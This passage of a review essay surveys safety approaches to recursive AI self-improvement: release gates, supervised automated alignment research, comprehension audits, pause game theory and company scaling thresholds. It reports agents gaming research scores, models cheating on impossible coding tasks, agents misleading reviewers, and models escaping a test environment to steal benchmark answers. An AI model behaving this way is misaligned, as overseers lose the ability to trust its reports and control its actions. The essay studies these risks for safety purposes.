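An AI agent that collects its own data by acting violates the first assumption, because each update can change what it encounters next. The fourth assumption is hard to check for an agent that can add tools, memory and search. Wang and colleagues see a key open problem in finding a measure of capacity that remains valid for such combinations. Even if all the assumptions hold, the rule controls error on a prediction task, not harm. For example, a model that approves every payment has almost no capacity but could still empty a bank account.

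The last assumption leads to a regress, since a system that can modify its gate needs another gate to protect the first. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or allowing only changes to the gate that preserve the cap, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

### Updates that cannot refer to the gate

One way to stop the regress is to make the system unable to propose changes to its gate. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, builds this restriction into Antahkarana, a software platform for running AI agents. A control layer scores the novelty and risk of each action an agent proposes, then allows the action, sends a notice or blocks it, depending on the score and the type of action. The system can propose changes to this policy, but only in a format for policy rules, such as a threshold or a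 blocked category. The format has no term for the tests, the verifier or the restrictions on policy changes, so the system cannot write an update that would disable them.

Other projects rely on instructions to protect the tests. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, the prompt for a self-modification task includes an instruction not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. Unlike Soni's format, an instruction doesn't protect the tests if the agent ignores it.

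Soni also treats changes that tighten the policy differently from those that loosen it. A tightening change can take effect automatically after passing the tests, while a loosening change always needs a person's approval. The gate determines mechanically which kind a change is, without relying on the proposer's description. The proposer must also predict how its change will affect recorded cases, and the gate closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

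In the demonstration, the system used evidence from near misses to propose lowering the notice threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. The change passed every stage and took effect without human approval, so the control layer began sending notices about actions with lower risk scores.

This is one successful change toward a stricter policy. If nobody ever approved a looser policy, the system could only become stricter, and it might end up blocking useful work. A stricter rule also isn't always safer. In a hospital, for example, a rule that blocked alarms to the nursing staff would count as stricter but could endanger patients.

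A later version of Antahkarana allows changes that improve the system's abilities. The gate requires a strict gain in verified correctness, and the improver still cannot edit the acceptance criteria. In a test with a small model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20 to 70 percent after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. The system adopted no changes on tasks that a capable model could already solve.

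The result suggests that a fixed gate can permit large gains when a system starts from a low level. The safety evidence is narrower. Soni checked the acceptance rules on all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate, which leaves out the parts of the system that learn, and confirmed that the checker caught five deliberately broken versions. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests and that checking the specification does not verify the full implementation. A restricted format controls only the updates that go through it, so an agent with another route into the computer might alter the gate without proposing an update.

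### Whether bounded improvement is still recursive

Whether a system with fixed limits counts as recursively self-improving depends on which part the limits hold fixed. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that adds to its own memory and proposes new skills, which take effect only after the user sees and confirms them. The paper does not claim recursive self-improvement, because the procedure that produces the improvements never changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the same criterion, which is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

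By this standard, Soni's threshold change is not recursive, since a lower threshold for notices doesn't help the system find better thresholds. The later version would qualify if the strategy it adopted also made it better at finding strategies, but the reported gain is in accuracy on questions. The limits in the two mathematical models allow recursion. In Moser and colleagues' loop, each accepted program makes the next proposals, and Wang and colleagues let a system change its own learning algorithm while the cap stays in place. A developer can therefore keep the gate fixed and still allow recursion, but only if the improver can change.

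There is little evidence that improvers get better, even among systems described as recursive. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that use the term for their own systems. Of the 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, only 4 compare an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Without that comparison, a later improver may seem better only because it had a better system to work on. They also point out that a fixed improver can produce real, repeatable gains, so developers can still improve their systems without recursion.

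Recursive self-improvement can also be limited. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied the term to a system meant to keep improving after it left the laboratory, within boundaries set by its designers. Chen and colleagues also distinguish "recursively" from "unboundedly" self-improving. Even a successful first update does not guarantee further improvement. Cai and colleagues construct two agents that start out identical and make the same successful first update. One can then improve further, while every later change to the other achieves nothing, and no measurement made before the first update can distinguish them.

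A system can therefore be both contained and recursively self-improving, in the sense most researchers now use, but it can't keep improving forever under the same limits. A score out of ten, for example, can rise at most ten times. To go further, someone has to add harder tasks, allow more time, raise the capacity cap or, as in Lu's experiment, open the other three gates to editing. Each step changes the limits, and guarantees based on the old limits don't show that the new ones are safe.

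*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests a way to check one such step, a change to the evaluator. Developers would run the old and new evaluators on the same frozen set of candidates and compare both with a protected reference. This would show which decisions had changed and whether the changes agreed with independent results. Somebody outside the loop would have to maintain the reference and decide when the limits may change.

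## Improvement supervised by people and by other AI systems

Supporters of supervision think that people, helped by AI systems they already trust, can decide when to change a system's limits and make similar decisions throughout the process. They would need enough opportunities to examine the work and stop it, but not a proof about the successor.

AI research has many points at which a person can refuse to continue. To produce a new model, a developer has to choose a research direction, collect training data, try out ideas in small experiments, commit a large share of its computers to a long training run, and test the intermediate versions (checkpoints). The developer then decides whether staff may use the model for further research and whether to release it to customers. A later review may also catch a flaw that an earlier one missed. A program that rewrites itself on one machine in a few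 seconds has no comparable points for review or refusal. The case for supervision therefore depends on improvement remaining a research process even as AI takes over more of its tasks.

### AI services and joint research

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can improve recursively without any single system rewriting itself. He reasoned that as AI takes over more human tasks, it will also take over the tasks people still do in AI research. That research will be automated piece by piece, and each better tool will speed up work on the next. One AI service might search for better network designs, another might test them, and a third might use the results to build a translation program. The services are themselves stable, and so is the translation program. It needs no ability to do AI research and stays the same until its developers replace it with a tested upgrade.

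Drexler distinguishes between participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means carrying out a step inside the research loop, which may slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that someone can intervene. Drexler assigns guidance and monitoring to people and makes their participation optional. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so they need not delay it. People would also continue to make strategic decisions, since a system that can make an excellent decision can offer them a list of excellent options instead.

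Unlike a gate, however, a monitor that never holds updates back may flag a bad one only after several more have built on it. Drexler considers this acceptable in basic research, because a new algorithm or training method need not affect the outside world until someone builds a product with it. But the AI agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 did damage without being products. Research and products are also less separate than Drexler envisaged, since Anthropic sells Claude and also uses it to write most of its code.

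Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose that people and AI systems work together at every stage of research, from choosing a problem and building a benchmark to running experiments, analysing errors and deciding what values a system should follow. No task would be reserved for people alone. Developers would measure how well an AI system collaborates on research and train it to do better, as they already do with coding. Weston and Foerster expect this to produce major new ideas faster than autonomous self-improvement would, and to give people more chances to steer.

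Their proposal deals more with how to reach superintelligence than with what happens afterward, because they expect success to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more skills, which weakens their argument about speed. If human partners eventually slow the work down, a company racing its competitors has a reason to drop them.

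*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some early evidence on whether human ideas still help. In 30 runs, an automated research system started with an idea from an experienced human researcher, and in 30 others it chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, the human researchers could not revise their ideas or work with the agents, so the study did not test the kind of collaboration Weston and Foerster have in mind.

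### Each system helps to check the next

If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, supervision has to improve too. The researcher Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people don't have to solve alignment once and for all, but only have to build a first automated alignment researcher that can help with the rest.

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way for supervision to grow with capability:

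1. A person facing a question that is too hard to judge alone splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model, which can handle harder questions.

Suppose the person has to decide whether a 10,000-line update is safe. One copy could list the files that control permissions, another could explain what changed in each, and a third could look for ways to misuse the changes. The person would still decide but would not have to read all 10,000 lines.

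Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how a similar idea could work for a series of models, although they doubt it would succeed. People and many copies of Agent *N* study how to align its successor, Agent *N*+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent *N*+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, Agent *N*+1 goes into use and helps to assess Agent *N*+2.

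The argument has the form of a mathematical induction, and it needs three conditions:

- **A trustworthy first system.** If Agent 0 is scheming, it can sabotage the research on Agent 1.
- **A small gap at each step.** Agent *N* and the people working with it must be able to do the research that Agent *N*+1 requires.
- **Checks that detect failure.** If Agent *N*+1 is not trustworthy, the assessment has to reveal this before anyone relies on it.

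Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent *N*+1 is going to do safety research, it must be trustworthy, and people must also be able to evaluate its research well enough to judge Agent *N*+2.

Unlike a step in a mathematical induction, each assessment here is only probably right. If every assessment has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 50 in a row are right is about 60 percent. A later assessment might catch an earlier mistake, but by then an untrustworthy agent would be helping to write the assessments.

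### Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a small version of this problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong model for an AI system more capable than they are. The weak model labelled training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learned from the labels. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

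(strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 80 percent after training on correct labels, a score of 75 percent after weak supervision recovers three quarters of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code with one another. Within five days, they recovered 97 percent of the gap. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

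The 97 percent figure probably overstates how well the methods work on other tasks. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods using the same data that produced the final score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47 percent on new coding tasks. The second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

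The transfer to a production-scale model was weaker still. Wen and colleagues took a method that had recovered 78 percent of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one method and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better adaptation might work.

The agents also found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong model choose that answer. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or changed one answer at a time to learn from the score which answers were right. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of them.

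People chose the problem, designed the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without one soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role people played. That role gave people considerable control here because the task had a single objective score. Anthropic picked the problem partly because it could be scored this way, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

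In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested something closer to one step of the induction. They assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 versus 156 on an index of general capability). Claude Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. The tests covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and revealing private information.

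In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. Anthropic reports that the best one closed 65 percent of the gap between the checkpoint's safety score and a perfect score, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. This is direct evidence that a weaker model can help align a slightly stronger one, but only for known failures that researchers can measure. The checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of score that the comparison used. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

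### Research that looks right but is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the induction could fail even if no agent is scheming. The agents could do their best and the reviewers could approve their work, yet the safety assessment could still be badly wrong.

Their argument depends on how well people can check different research tasks. People can usually check a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. They can also tell whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down exact criteria. Other tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Every safety assessment includes at least two such tasks.

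Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about how the system will behave in real use.

The other is combining pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. But suppose all ten report their experiments correctly but rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false and the results are not evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5 percent, roughly 3,000 times as high as the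 independent calculation suggests.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in automated research may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. One might name a test file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
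- Copies of a model share the same weights and training data, so they are more likely to make the same mistake than separate human researchers are.
- Agents may produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Later safety arguments may use concepts that no person can follow.

If agents also begin to design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

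Science often corrects its errors through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but in alignment research, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

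Iterated amplification does not clearly solve the problem. Some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, still require difficult judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also find no existing method that satisfactorily combines answers whose uncertainties are correlated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this family of supervision methods in production.

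The objection is serious, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often such errors occur. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, but that cheating was detected. To study errors that escape detection, they suggest asking one team to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another to try to find them with AI assistance.

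### The last piece of human alignment work

The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. If people build an automated alignment researcher, start the process and take no further part, the last alignment work they do is building that first system, which is either aligned or not. Conitzer allows a possible exception for a system that could simulate people faithfully and consult the simulations. A less faithful simulation would depend on the system's learned model of people, which developers would already have had to get right.

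Leike sees the first automated researcher as a more modest goal than a complete solution to alignment. Conitzer argues that this system must be good enough for everything that follows, because nobody will correct it later. Their disagreement depends on whether people can still reject later systems. If they can, as in the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, people do more alignment work each time they assess a new system, and Conitzer's argument doesn't apply.

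Conitzer doubts that such a veto would mean much. A judge deciding on bail may rarely overrule a program that labels the defendant "high-risk", even though judges are familiar with bail decisions and the program is fairly simple. Overruling a superhuman system's advice about an even more capable system would be much harder. People might keep approving each step long after they had stopped really judging it. Conitzer still accepts that if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, some automated alignment research is better than none.

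### What the replies can answer

One reply is to give automated researchers only problems with measurable results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, citing Bowkis and colleagues, did this so that they could judge whether a method worked by tests chosen in advance. In their main study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct the ten kinds of failure in small open models. For all ten, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen.

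The study also required each agent to describe its method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor read the code before it ran. A later search of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight included an attempt to mislead the reviewer. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a success.

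These results show that automated alignment research can work when the tests are good. Someone still has to decide which failures to test, and no test exists for a failure nobody has thought of. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their set-up also illustrates the worry about shared errors. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that read their code and the final check for cheating, so a blind spot in the model could affect all three.

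Drexler is more optimistic about AI systems checking one another, arguing that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. But models with similar training can make the same mistake without colluding. Using models from different companies might make shared mistakes less common.

Anthropic hopes eventually to go beyond measurable problems. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that, to confirm the training had worked, someone would need either a way to grade the harder research or a reliable theory of when skills carry over.

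Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to address the problem of people approving work they don't understand. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. If the team cannot explain it, work on that research stops, along with any release that depends on it, until the team has corrected the problem.

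This would make human understanding part of the gate, which brings back the original dilemma between restraint and improvement. Bodkin and colleagues soften the dilemma by not expecting a team to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can, though they do require a thorough understanding of the design, the implementation and the research process. A team could therefore pass the audit by explaining exactly how it trained a successor, without knowing why the successor behaves as it does.

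## The case for not starting until conditions are met

Proofs, fixed limits and supervision all restrain a process that is already running. Some researchers and campaigners want to act earlier, by deciding whether and when the process may start.

Refusing to start is like a gate that rejects every update for a time. It is trivially sound, and it avoids most of the difficulties of the other approaches. Nobody has to judge a successor they can't understand, spread an error budget across a million updates, or write axioms about human society. People also make the decision while they still do enough of the research themselves to understand it.

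That last advantage may be temporary. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Piper (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reduce human oversight as their models become more powerful. If hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research, there won't be enough human attention to monitor them. The person in charge would still be reading one AI-written report on the next generation of models when another arrived. On this account, people lose control because the companies' plan succeeds, so Piper wants outsiders to regulate the companies.

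Starting too early is also a worse mistake than waiting too long, because the developer may be unable to stop. A developer who waits too long misses out on benefits in the meantime but can still start. Conitzer adds that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and doubts that anyone clearly anticipated them. A list of safeguards drawn up before the start would probably have gaps too.

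### Disagreement about what would happen

In October 2026, at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group on when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list, and the others spent two sessions filling in a spreadsheet.

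The members' conditions had little in common. Some wanted fewer weaknesses in the world's computer systems, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with the good of humanity. One condition ruled out an AI that would launch space probes and seize most of the universe, and Conitzer doesn't think it was meant as a joke.

Part of the trouble was that "starting" is hard to define. AI already handles some of the steps in producing the next model, and the group had to ask whether the term would apply if people only supplied hardware or approved each step. Conitzer suspects the deeper cause was that members imagined different outcomes. The process might stall. It might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still acted mainly in the digital world, or AI that ran factories and robots but reasoned in terms people could follow. Or people might be unable to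 understand what the AI was doing at all. Even if it asked for their opinion, they could be no more help than a dog whose owner asks whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

Better cybersecurity would help with the first of these outcomes but do little about the last. Conitzer isn't sure how to argue that any one of them is more likely than another, and wants clarity on how to think about them before anyone starts. That is reasonable, but nobody has a test for when that clarity has been reached. A temporary restraint is hard to distinguish from a permanent ban unless its supporters can state what would end it.

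The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, is trying to fill this gap with its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It expects recursive self-improvement to arrive through many compounding gains rather than one breakthrough, so any threshold will mark a point in a gradual process. It plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies on risk thresholds and on procedures for escalating a warning. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* begins to address the problem of distinguishing recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

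### A game between two developers

A developer with good reasons to wait still has to consider its rivals. Conitzer models the choice as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it. Each process also causes an expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer. If the damage adds up, a player's payoffs are:

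- 1 − 2*r* if both start;
- 1 − *r* if only this player starts;
- −*r* if only the other player starts;
- 0 if neither starts.

The table gives the results for three values of *r*, followed by a case in which the damage does not add up.

| Damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Starting benefits both |
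| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Abstaining is best for each |
| *r* = 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Coordination problem |

When the damage from each player's start adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other player does, so each does better by starting if *r* is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss if *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each has a reason to start but both would be better off if neither did. When *r* is above 1, starting leaves even the player who starts worse off.

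At the other extreme, a second process adds no damage. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it, and nobody knows which. If one player has already started, the other gets 1 − *r* by joining and −*r* by abstaining, so joining is better by 1. If neither has started and *r* is 3/2, starting is a mistake. Both abstaining is therefore stable, and so is both starting, although both starting is worse for everyone. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a Stag Hunt.

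Conitzer compares AI companies to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone, but if one lights candles, the other doesn't make the house any safer by going without. Conitzer thinks the tenants would get into this situation only through habit, perhaps because they had always lit tiny candles and the shops now sell only large ones. AI companies may similarly expect one another to push ahead because they always have.

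The damage a second process adds probably lies between these extremes. If it is half the damage from the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1 and a coordination problem when *r* is between 1 and 2. Abstaining is best regardless of what the other player does only when *r* is above 2.

The kind of agreement developers need depends on which case they are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so they need inspections and penalties. In a coordination problem, neither side gains by cheating if it expects the other to abstain, so reliable assurance may be enough. When abstaining is best for each side whatever the other does, a developer needs no agreement and only has to accept the estimate of the damage.

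News coverage has favoured the Prisoner's Dilemma description. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Some people at the FAR.AI event rejected the label, and Conitzer reports that most of those present would put *r* far above 3/2. Anyone who puts *r* that high cannot justify starting by calling the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, and would have to argue instead that a rival's process makes their own nearly harmless by comparison.

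Conitzer's players also agree on *r*, but real developers may not. Suppose the damage is the same whether one developer starts or both do, and one believes *r* is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The first will start. The second expects a disaster, but given that the first will start, it does better by joining (−1/2) than by staying out (−3/2), so one optimist is enough to make both start.

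### A pause that rivals can check

Anthropic thinks that more time to deal with the technology would probably be good, and expects that it would slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

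Checking compliance is the hardest part. Anthropic points out that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and that the equipment has many other uses. Whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Countries have verified other agreements, such as the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that the inspections and the trust behind them took decades to build. A pause on automated research might be even harder to check than a pause on training. An inspector could see that a data centre was running, but would need access to the work itself to tell whether the agents were fixing a product or designing a successor.

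One possible solution is a trusted outsider with that access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rivals could not check METR's reasoning, so they could rely on such a report only if they trusted METR.

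In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

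The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement followed a breach in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count by Andrew Trask in which signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were heavily represented among them.

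In September one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, went further and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios quoted his post in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Neither proposal restrains any developer yet.

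Some campaigners want limits sooner. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to a joint statement by heads of state in September by calling for immediate limits on companies' use of recursive self-improvement. Brakel's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) in November.

### What company thresholds require

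Without an international agreement, each company decides for itself when automated AI research has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, sets a threshold that the company can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has to meet several conditions:

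- AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower threshold, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

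The July version also excludes the case in which AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue. The exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to detect an intelligence explosion, but it suits containment less well, because people can lose track of research done mostly by AI even if capabilities rise at the old pace.

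At the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects and keep logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. It aims to become better at finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached that goal in October 2026 for its safeguards against biological weapons. Finding jailbreaks protects against dangerous users but has little bearing on self-improvement.

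None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's unilateral commitment at this threshold as a promise to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Under that standard, a developer should argue convincingly that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard unilaterally.

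Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can meet the higher standard or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing safety case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with rivals that can't make such a case, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

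*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its central promise never to train a system without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. But if the damage from separate self-improvement processes adds up, running one fewer makes everyone safer even when competitors continue.

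Anthropic has since concluded that it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10 in which the company bases this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The company is still evaluating the implications. Anthropic also admits in the filing that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

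In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. A developer can't use a threshold to decide whether to start if it learns months later that the threshold was crossed. Counting expected progress helps, but outsiders then have to trust forecasts they cannot see.

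OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Critical is the level that matters for self-improvement, because a company could use a model to build successors without releasing it.

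*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes two main criticisms. OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. And in its report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator, although outsiders had tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking.

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause some work on its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI paused the run because of the Hugging Face breach, evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and rapid progress in its internal research. It did not report crossing its self-improvement threshold, and it intends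 to revise the framework.

### The case against waiting

A long pause could delay treatments for people who are ill now, because Anthropic expects AI that can automate its own development to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. But Anthropic also expects slower processes outside the laboratory to limit how soon most people see the effects. For example, no amount of intelligence can shorten the time it takes to learn what a drug does over decades of use. To the extent that this is true, people would lose less from a pause than one would expect from the speed of the research. Today's models would also continue to spread through the economy during a pause.

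The greater worry is that only cautious developers would stop. Anthropic argues that the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Many people also believe a pause would give China an advantage, although Nolan reports that some experts favour an agreement with verification and mutual limits, as in nuclear arms control.

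This is a strong objection to a company or country pausing alone. It is weaker against a pause that rivals can verify, but nobody can yet verify one. Until someone can, the argument for staying ahead depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only while it is ahead, and its other promise applies only if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Closely matched companies with weak safeguards could therefore all accept the argument and never slow down.

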